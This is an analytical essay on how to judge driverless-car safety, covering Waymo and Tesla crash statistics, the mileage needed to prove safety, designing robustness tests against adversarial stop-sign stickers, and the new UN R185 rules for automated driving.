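For IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers collected every operator's crash reports and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which the automation was switched off, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They assumed, for example, that a person would report a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22 percent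 of the crashes met that standard, and 64 of those crashes involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Those 64 crashes in 50 million miles work out to 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the corresponding human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. It was lower by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin.

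The Austin result probably means little. Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024, and human drivers crash about four times per million miles, so one crash more or less can completely change the result of a short trial. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. Although injury crashes are a different measure, this makes a lasting problem in Austin unlikely. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the smaller advantage in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

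The most obvious weakness is that the researchers judged crashes by hand. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. In the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) call their method "unsustainable" as fleets grow and say that the results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied. Still, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have had to dismiss 139 crashes wrongly to produce the whole difference. People also fail to report about half of all crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

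Rear-end collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's own figures, and they are the type in which Waymo improves least on human drivers (48 percent fewer). If its cars often braked for false signs or phantom obstacles, drivers behind would hit them more often. Teoh and his co-authors found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers do, and that other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often. Needless braking may still cause some of those crashes, but evidently not enough for Waymo cars to be hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

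### Waymo on the other three tests

On surface streets in its five main areas, Waymo passes the overall test by a wide margin. It also passes the group test for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists when each is treated as a single group. The published results don't show whether it passes for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, and even a record of no injuries would be weak evidence. If human drivers would be expected to injure two members of a group over the same miles, a fleet only as safe as those drivers would still have a 14 percent chance of injuring none ($e^{-2}$).

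The careful-driver test is harder to apply. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog calls it a "way too low" bar. To match Waymo's injury record, careful drivers would need 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average. Nobody knows whether they have that few, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo therefore uses a careful driver as the standard when it assesses how well its cars avoid collisions, but not when it compares crash rates.

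Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers, including a group with newer cars. Waymo had 92 percent fewer claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference, though the newer-car group can still include drunk drivers.

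Waymo clearly fails the careful-driver test in some situations. A competent, attentive driver would rarely drive past a school bus with its stop arm out, or between cones into a closed lane.

Crash statistics cannot settle whether a risk is unreasonable, and Waymo does not claim they can. It uses its safety case to decide whether each software release is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record. Crash counts also leave out harm that occurs without a crash, such as a death that could result if a car delayed first responders. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal urge NHTSA to collect data on sudden stops, traffic violations and interference with emergency services. They cite a report that five Waymo cars blocked first responders during a shooting.

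### Tesla and the missing mileage

Comparable evidence on other operators is mostly missing. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, whose robotaxi service has since closed, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but it could not calculate crash rates without their mileage. The American data don't cover Baidu's robotaxis in China.

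Tesla is the most interesting missing case because its robotaxis rely on cameras alone. In July 2026 the company said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That claim depends heavily on which incidents Tesla considers notable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found three driverless crashes a month from May to July in the company's reports to NHTSA. By the end of September the newsletter had counted 24 crashes in nearly two million miles, or about 12 per million.

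Tesla's rate of about 12 crashes per million miles is not directly comparable with the human rate of 4.06, because it includes minor collisions that few people would report to the police. If 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, its rate would be about 2.6. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025, so the share may be higher. A range from 2.6 to 12 is too wide to show whether these cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The low end is still twice Waymo's rate, although it would correspond to only about five crashes.

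An earlier estimate has the same problem. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, mostly with a safety monitor on board, and put the rate at nearly four times that of human drivers. More recently, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) listed eight crashes of Tesla's purpose-built taxi in its first two months of service. Four involved cars without a human supervisor. Most of the eight were minor, such as a car hitting a pothole at 5 miles per hour, but one sent someone to hospital.

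Even good mileage figures would not isolate the effect of leaving out lidar, because crash rates also depend on software, maps, streets and staff. In five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, whose remote staff advise the cars but do not steer them.

Tesla publishes far more data on its supervised driver-assistance system, but Markey and Blumenthal list several reasons to distrust the comparison with human drivers. Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared fairly new Teslas with the whole American fleet. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds, so Tesla's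 statistics would omit a crash if the driver took control six seconds before impact. Even a fair comparison would be poor evidence about the safety of cars without a human supervisor.

### What the record implies about attacks

Waymo built its record without anyone proving that its perception is robust to physical attack. This is awkward for the argument that cars should stay off the road until such a proof exists. If people had driven those 271 million miles themselves, Waymo's figures imply 55 more crashes with serious injury or death. (The real number would be lower, because some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home.)

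The crash record also puts an upper bound on the harm attacks can have done so far. If someone fooled a Waymo car into hitting a pedestrian on a surface street, that crash is among the 183 with injuries, whether or not anyone recognised the cause. The one gap is crashes that a Waymo car causes without being hit, as could happen if it brakes for a false sign and two other vehicles collide. Neither Waymo's figures nor the human benchmark include vehicles that made no contact.

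Attacks would have to cause serious crashes quite often to cancel the benefit. Avoiding 55 serious crashes in 271 million miles works out to one every 4.9 million miles, so attacks would have to cause an additional one at the same rate. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA noted in October 2025, that would be one every two and a half weeks. Nothing in the public record suggests that attacks cause serious crashes nearly that often.

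This calculation is less reliable for attacks than for weather, because attackers can respond to the fleet. Next winter's snow will probably resemble last winter's, but the number of attacks could jump from almost none to many on the day someone posts a pattern that works, and a larger fleet is a more tempting target. Millions of miles driven with few or no attackers are good evidence about average error but very weak evidence about the worst case.

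The record is also limited to cars with lidar and radar on mapped streets, mostly in warm cities, with people available to help the cars when needed. It doesn't apply to a company that uses only cameras, and only part of it applies to Waymo's own cars on freeways or in a snowy city. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a new operator or a new climate than for Waymo's existing service.

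### Kalra and Groves on the price of waiting

The best-known case for early deployment is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), published by RAND, an American policy institute. It uses 500 scenarios to compare allowing automated cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early deployment saved more lives in the long term in all the scenarios, and in the near term in most.

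In one example, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 instead and reach the same share of miles in 30 years, they save 580,000 lives.

A rough version of the calculation shows where the difference comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is about

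$$L = D\,s\,g$$

where $D$ is the number of road deaths without automated cars, $s$ the share of miles that these cars drive, and $g$ how much safer they are. With 37,000 deaths a year, cars that drive 10 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer save 370 lives. Cars that drive 80 percent of the miles and are 90 percent safer save about 26,600. If $D$ stays fixed while $s$ and $g$ rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, early deployment saves 777,000 lives by 2070 and late deployment 400,000, which is almost the same ratio as in RAND's model. Only about 53,000 of the 777,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving.

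Early deployment therefore saves lives mainly by making good cars common sooner. Kalra and Groves assume that more driving on public roads makes the cars improve faster, which may be less true now that developers can generate many of their training scenes. Even if the cars became 90 percent safer by 2035 without any deployment, went on sale then, and took 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles driven, the same rough calculation gives 533,000 lives saved. That is far fewer than 777,000, because people take decades to replace their cars whenever the new ones arrive.

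Waymo's fleet seems to have gone well beyond the 10 percent mark, and for injury crashes beyond 75 percent too, so the case for letting it operate is stronger than the one RAND made. Kalra and Groves did not model attackers, however, and RAND lists cybersecurity among the issues that safety figures alone do not settle. Kalra also stopped short of recommending deployment at 10 percent. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, so Kalra thought that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says that this had no influence on the report.)

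One objection is that a model of total deaths doesn't account for who dies. In the cargo-bike example, cyclists would face more risk so that people in cars could be safer. The objection is sound in principle, but Waymo's figures suggest that its service has so far made pedestrians and cyclists safer too. A regulator could guard against unequal risk by requiring results for each group, without making every operator wait until its system is nearly perfect.

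Consent is a related worry. Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but nearby cyclists have not agreed to help a company improve its software. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either, and if robotaxis lower their risk, it is hard to see what they have lost. The objection has more force when nobody knows whether the risk goes up or down. For example, if a new operator does not publish its mileage, people on the street cannot look up the risk they bear.

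Shared failures are the most serious problem with the case for early deployment. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet run the same software and can fail together. If 1,000 cars each have a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day, and the failures are independent, about one car fails per day and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about one in nine million. If instead there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that all the cars fail together, the average is still one failure a day, but the failures come 1,000 at a time. The two fleets come out equally safe in a model that adds up expected deaths.

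The crash record might well not show the difference, because the second fleet has a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 days without a single failure. Waymo has already had a mild example of a shared fault, when one software release in August 2025 made cars throughout its fleet prone to driving past stopped school buses. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since an operator can correct or stop every car within hours or days, far sooner than a city's human drivers could be retrained. Trying each release on a few cars first would catch some shared faults, but it would not reveal a pattern that an attacker has not yet designed.

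## What testing can demonstrate before deployment

Waymo built its safety record with cars that were already carrying passengers, but a regulator deciding on a new operator, climate or software release would like evidence before deployment. Test cars would have to drive an impractical number of miles to produce convincing statistics on deaths.

### Hundreds of millions of clean miles

Suppose that a car has a probability $F$ of a fatal crash in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-F)^n$. If a car only as safe as a human driver would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, the record shows with 95 percent confidence that the test car is safer. The mileage needed is

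$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

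That figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the same calculation gives about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers by a given amount takes far more miles, because the required mileage grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two death rates. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement would take 11 billion miles, and that a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion.

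The human rate also changes from year to year. The table shows the formula's results for the 1994 and 2013 rates from Kalra and Paddock, the 2021 to 2025 rates from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and the newest rate, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
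|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1.73 | 173 million |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 217 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

A fleet that met the 2021 standard exactly would need another 77 million clean miles to meet the latest one. (The latest rate is slightly flattering, since fewer people die per mile in the first half of the year than in the second.)

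Injuries are common enough that a developer could drive the required miles before launch. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But test cars usually have a trained driver who takes over when something looks wrong, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such reconstructions depend on the simulation model and may not be conclusive.

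### What a software update does to the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that, strictly speaking, test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. A fleet that drives two million miles a week needs more than two and a half years to reach 275 million. If its software changes every three months, each version gets about 26 million miles. Even if no one is killed in those miles, they show only that the version's fatality rate is below 11.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about ten times the human rate.

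Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all the earlier miles seems wasteful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a cautious way to reuse them. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 percent sure, before any road test, that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10 percent, which is that the car is only just as safe as a human. The starting odds are therefore 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. If $p$ is the human rate and $\epsilon$ the engineers' target, $n$ clean miles multiply the odds by $e^{n(p-\epsilon)}$, so

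$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\epsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

If the engineers start out only 10 percent sure, the same method demands 476 million, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

Suppose the car has driven those 69 million clean miles and the developer then replaces its software. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no more miles. If they are 99 percent sure, they need another 19 million, which would take a fleet that drives two million miles a week nearly ten weeks. If they are 80 percent sure, they need about 170 million more. That exceeds the original 69 million because the method allows for the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not, which more clean miles by the old version cannot rule out.

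Such confidence can also be misplaced, as it presumably was before the Waymo release behind the school bus violations.

A change of surroundings causes a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levelled off. This was a change to easier conditions, with the share of adverse scenarios falling from 14 to 9 percent. An operator moving from Phoenix to a snowy city could not reasonably assume that the new conditions were no worse.

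### Why clean miles are weak evidence about attacks

The mileage formula treats every mile as an independent draw from the same mix of conditions, which is only roughly true even of ordinary driving. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out how confident an assessor can be in a car whose successive miles may not be independent. Attackers cause a more serious problem because they choose when and where the difficult miles occur.

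Attackers also learn which patterns work. If each new pattern has a one percent chance of fooling a car, an attacker who tries 100 independent patterns has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it against any car with the same software.

A road test without serious crashes can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical example of two fleets shows. Cars in the first fleet have rare, independent faults that cause an average of one serious crash per 300 million miles. The second fleet has no such faults, but a certain printed pattern makes its cars miss a stop sign on 10 percent of approaches. If each fleet is tested for 275 million miles and nobody uses the pattern, the second is certain to have no serious crash, while the first has only a 40 percent chance of having none.

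Then somebody posts the pattern online, and it appears on 20 signs. Thirty of the second fleet's cars pass each of these signs every day, and one missed sign in 100 leads to a serious crash. The number of serious crashes is

$$H = k\,r\,p\,h\,T$$

where $k$ is the number of signs, $r$ the passes per sign per day, $p$ the chance that the pattern works on one pass, $h$ the chance that a missed sign causes a serious crash, and $T$ the number of days before the operator stops it. In a week, this comes to 4.2 serious crashes. The first fleet, which looked worse in testing, would take about 12 years to have as many.

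Miles driven without attackers don't measure $p$ or $T$. Testers can measure $p$ by attacking the car themselves, and an operator can measure $T$ by running a drill. If the operator routes its cars around the signs within an hour, the expected number of serious crashes falls from 4.2 to 0.025.

### Scenarios and coverage

In scenario testing, engineers choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur. A scenario specifies a road, the weather and what each road user does over time. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, for example, engineers might vary five factors: the child's speed, the distance to the car, the car's speed, the light and the rain. Five values for each factor give 3,125 combinations, all of which a simulator can run. That is too many for a crew on a test track, but 25 well-chosen runs are enough to include every pair of values from different factors, and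 125 are enough to include every combination of three.

These counts measure how thoroughly the tests cover the engineers' own list. Coverage of real driving also depends on how often each situation occurs, which is why Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an operating domain by the frequencies of its scenarios as well as by the scenarios themselves. The overall failure rate is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + w_0\,p_0$$

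where $w_i$ is the share of driving that scenario $i$ represents, $p_i$ the car's failure rate in it, $w_0$ the share that no scenario represents, and $p_0$ the unknown failure rate there. If the tests represent 99.9 percent of driving, the car never fails in them, and it fails in one in 100 of the remaining situations, it still fails once in 100,000 situations.

Engineers can also test a rare situation efficiently if they know how often it occurs. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in blinding glare in one of every 10,000 driving scenarios. If a car fails 20 times in 1,000 simulated runs of that situation, it accounts for about two failures per million scenarios. Engineers would need about ten million runs of ordinary driving to see the same 20 failures. This method works for weather because engineers can estimate its frequency from records. Adversarial patches have no stable frequency, so engineers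 have to report how the car performs when attacked and treat the number of attacks as a separate assumption.

### Tracks, simulators and the gap between them

A track test uses the real car, with its own sensors and brakes, in real light. It is the best way to find out whether a printed pattern can fool the car's perception system, but it is slow, and a track lacks the clutter of a city street. A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone, but it may not reproduce the situation accurately.

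Engineers can test a driving system by connecting only its software to a simulated world, by adding the car's real computer, or by running a whole car on a track with virtual traffic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation with a mixture of real and virtual elements. The mixture raised similarity to real camera images from 0.21 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 means identical, and cut lidar error by more than 60 percent. However, the typical operating distances were only 40 to 120 centimetres, so these figures may not hold at the longer distances on a road.

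*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a simulator can mislead. It causes false confidence if the simulated car passes a test that the real car would fail, and a false alarm if the reverse happens. The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and with the real car.

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
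|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 171 | 9 |
| Simulated car fails | 12 | 8 |

The simulator and track results match in 179 cases, or almost 90 percent. But the simulator missed nine of the 17 real failures, so it would be a poor basis for approving a car.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as how closely the sensor data matched and whether the car behaved the same way. A simulator whose images look right may still give the wrong test result. A better check measures how the error affects the car's movement, as *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) does. When perception ran on simulated sensor data, the car's position along the road drifted by at least 3.33 metres in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 0.81 metres in the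 baseline. A drift of 3.33 metres is more than a fifth of the distance a car needs to brake hard from 30 miles per hour.

Perception is probably the hardest part to simulate. Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception. They said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour, among other things, are costly or difficult to reproduce.

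Another method needs less computation because it leaves out the sensors. A perception error model takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and adds the kinds of error a real perception system makes, such as a missing cyclist or a distance two metres too long. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) presents this as a way to avoid detailed sensor modelling while keeping computation low. The method is useful for testing how a planner handles errors that engineers have already measured.

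A simulation that represents the scene as a list of objects cannot predict the effect of a new attack, because the list doesn't include details such as a sticker on a sign or a scratch on a lens. The simulation also needs to reproduce how long errors last. If it drops a cyclist from 10 percent of images at random, the chance of the cyclist disappearing for ten images in a row is one in ten billion. But low sun can make a real detector miss the same cyclist for half a second, which is ten images at 20 images per second.

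### Platforms for testing under attack

Researchers have begun to build test systems that include attacks. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MetAdv, a platform that connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles. It can apply 23 digital and 10 physical attacks to ten perception models and to complete driving systems. Tests can start in software, move to a driving cockpit with real hardware and end in a vehicle. The paper lists five commercial vehicles, including Teslas and a Xiaomi, and two small laboratory robots.

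MetAdv also records drivers' eye movements and brain activity, and counts how often they take over. These measurements are useful for evaluating driver assistance but irrelevant to driverless taxis. The published description, a three-page demonstration paper, shows that one platform can run many kinds of attack, but it gives no attack success rates, so it doesn't show how any car performs. The attacks it names are also already published, so a developer could train against them in advance.

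*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three learned models ran in an Audi Q8 and predicted its path at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, while a separate system drove. Without an attack, the predicted final position was off by less than 0.1 metres. A single-step attack raised the error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and a stronger, ten-step attack raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres.

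The models' ranking depended on the junction. Under the stronger attack, the model built on a transformer, a common type of neural network, had the largest final error of the three models at two junctions and the smallest at the third. Testing at a single junction could therefore have misidentified the most robust model.

The attack changed the models' numerical inputs, which included the positions of nearby vehicles and the shape of the lane. It started from perception that was already compromised, so it does not show whether a sticker or a lamp could cause the same changes. Mohan and colleagues allowed every number to change by up to 0.05, whatever its unit, which is five centimetres for the position of another car. If they measured lane curvature per metre, as is usual, the same change can make a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the eight-metre errors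 may therefore come from changes that no physical attack would produce.

### What a robustness test would have to specify

A useful test has to start with a threat model, which defines what the attacker can reach, know and change. Without these limits no car could pass, since an attacker could cover a stop sign with a bin bag. The limits also make clear which attacks a pass does not cover.

Testers should keep some types of attack secret from the developer, because resistance to one type often doesn't carry over to another. A developer who knows every type in the test can train on them and pass without making the car much safer against anything else.

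The testers should also include adaptive attackers, because many defences that stop existing patches fail against new ones. Such attackers need access to the car's software, which most real attackers lack. Testers can therefore report one result with access, which is closer to the worst case, and one without, which is closer to the risk on the road today.

At least part of the test needs printed patterns and a real car on a track, because a pattern that fools the detector on a computer may fail when printed or seen from a distance. Testers should report what the car did, since an attack can fool the detector in most images without changing how the car drives.

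The records also have to distinguish missed objects from false detections. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

Tests must also require accuracy in ordinary conditions. A car that stopped for every red object would do very well in a test of hidden stop signs but would be dangerous in traffic. The pass mark should be based on the harm that failures would cause, because no detection score inherently marks the point at which a car becomes safe. The developer has to repeat the test after updates, since retraining may introduce new weaknesses.

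### A worked example for a stop sign

The illustrative settings below describe a test of whether someone can hide a stop sign that is missing from the car's map, for example at roadworks.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Printed stickers on up to a fifth of the sign, no access to the car |
| Withheld attacks | Two families that the developer has not seen |
| Adaptive attackers | Six weeks with a copy of the perception software |
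| Physical trials | Real sign on a closed track at 30 mph, in dry and wet conditions, by day and at dusk |
| System-level measure | The car stops before the line without braking hard |
| Ordinary accuracy | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 clean signs missed |
| Pass threshold | The strongest pattern works on fewer than 1 percent of approaches |
| Retesting | Every release that changes perception |

The car has to recognise the sign while it can still stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, work at NIST, the American standards institute, and propose judging perception by this distance. For a speed $s$ in kilometres per hour, a reaction time $r$ in seconds and a friction coefficient $f$, their formula is

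$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, this gives a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. They call this a comfortable stop, but the dry figure implies braking at about 7 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the rate Wang and colleagues count as safe, the dry distance is about 40 metres. A car that cannot recognise a sign at 51 metres could still pass the test on wet asphalt by slowing to 20 miles per hour, which shortens the stopping distance to about 26 metres.

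Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and low sun reduced detection the most, and that performance fell further when an object was also partly covered. They worked mainly in simulation and used real recordings only as a qualitative check. Still, their results suggest that testers should try stickers in poor light as well as in clear daylight.

The 1 percent threshold comes from an assumption about harm. Suppose that the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a year to signs with stickers, that one missed sign in 100 leads to a serious crash, and that the regulator will accept no more than one such crash a year. The attack may then succeed on at most

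$$p = \frac{1}{10{,}000 \times 0.01} = 0.01$$

of approaches. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the car has to stop correctly on 299 approaches in a row, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. If it fails once, it needs 473 approaches in all. At five minutes each, 299 approaches take about 25 hours, and repeating them in four combinations of road surface and light takes about 100. That is far more practical than driving 275 million miles. But if one missed sign in ten led to a serious crash, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent and each combination would take 2,995 approaches.

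Spreading the 299 approaches over many patterns and averaging the results could hide a pattern that always works. If testers tried 30 patterns ten times each, and one worked every time while the rest never did, the average success rate would be only 3.3 percent, although an attacker who knew the right pattern would always succeed. Testers should therefore search for the strongest pattern in simulation and short track trials, then use it for all 299 approaches. These have to be new runs, because a pattern that did best in a few trials may partly have been lucky.

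To verify ordinary accuracy, the perception system must detect about 30,000 clean signs without a miss. That is more than a test track can provide, but recordings from ordinary test driving can supply enough. Testers would also need a separate trial of false signs with its own threshold. A needless stop usually does less harm than a missed sign, but if a car stores detected signs in memory, a single false detection may be enough to affect it.

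### Two objections to such tests

Developers have an incentive to train for a fixed test. Volkswagen went further, selling diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. A perception model could also perform better in a test than on the road without anyone intending it, for instance by becoming unusually good at identifying the signs on one test track.

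Testers can make it harder for developers to train for a test by withholding the attack patterns and using new ones for each attempt, since every failed attempt gives the developer some information. They should also limit the number of attempts, because a car with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Some training for the test is still useful. If the test includes patterns that people can already download, a car that has learned to resist them is safer on the road.

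The opposite objection is that testing with adaptive attackers never ends, because someone may always find a better attack later. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for scenario testing to have proper stopping rules and estimates of the remaining risk, and attack testing needs both at least as much. One simple stopping rule is to fix the effort in advance. The test then supports a limited claim, for example that five specialists with full access found no pattern above the threshold in six weeks.

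Testers can also estimate the chance that another attempt will find a new weakness. If six weaknesses each turn up only once in 200 attempts, that chance is about 6 in 200, or 3 percent. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have not yet seen. The 3 percent figure holds only if later attackers work much as the testers did, so an approval should expire after a set time, and sooner if someone publishes a new kind of attack.

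The uncertainty that remains after testing is a reason to expand in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet starts small and grows as safe operation justifies more confidence. This helps against attacks as well as ordinary faults. If a tenth as many cars pass each altered sign, an alteration that testers missed causes about a tenth as many crashes before the operator can respond.

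## What current standards and laws require

None of the rules described in this section requires a developer to pass a robustness test like the stop sign test. The most important new rules come from the United Nations, and they largely let manufacturers and their assessors decide what to test and what result is good enough.

### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their technical content is much the same, and both apply from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3 the car drives itself, but a person has to take over when asked.

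The UN has two texts on automated driving systems because countries belong to different treaties, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law blog Inside Global Tech. The European Union, Japan and South Korea apply the 1958 Agreement. Under it, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and the other participating countries recognise the approval. The United States, China and Canada belong to the 1998 Agreement, whose regulations bind a country only after it writes them into its own law.

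R185 is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when the six months are up, at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply it on that date. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which cannot be right for R185.)

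The global regulation is further from taking effect. Under the procedure described in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 Agreement should start a national process to adopt all or part of the text once the forum has voted for it. A country that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing.

Officials have also drafted a long guidance document for both texts, but it adds no obligations. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The first applications for approval could therefore arrive before the guidance is final.

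### From management system to monitoring

A company that wants R185 approval for a driverless taxi on city streets needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may release software and checking suppliers' work. Auditors examine these procedures over the whole life of the product. Because they assess the company rather than the car, a company with excellent procedures could still build a detector that stickers can fool.

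The company also needs evidence about the car itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests. The simulator must meet its own credibility criteria, which is sensible because simulators can miss many real failures.

The safety case then connects this evidence to claims. One claim might be that the taxi stops at every stop sign in its operational design domain. The argument might be that the map lists the permanent signs and the camera finds the temporary ones, and the evidence might be track trials and recordings. A good assessor would notice that the argument depends on the camera alone at roadworks, and ask what happens if somebody puts a sticker on the sign.

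It is less clear that the assessor has to ask about attacks. The European Commission's proposed guidance on paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 of R185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), sets out four criteria for how well the tests cover real driving: the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to a footnote, none of these can reliably document coverage on its own. All four suit ordinary driving better than attacks.

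Paragraph 8.3.3.1 allows the authority to run confirmatory tests. The Commission's proposal lets the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and run them in simulation. Other draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows assessors to vary, within reason, the starting conditions and surroundings of tests the manufacturer has already run. These powers would easily cover a test using a stop sign with a sticker on it, but apparently no rule requires one.

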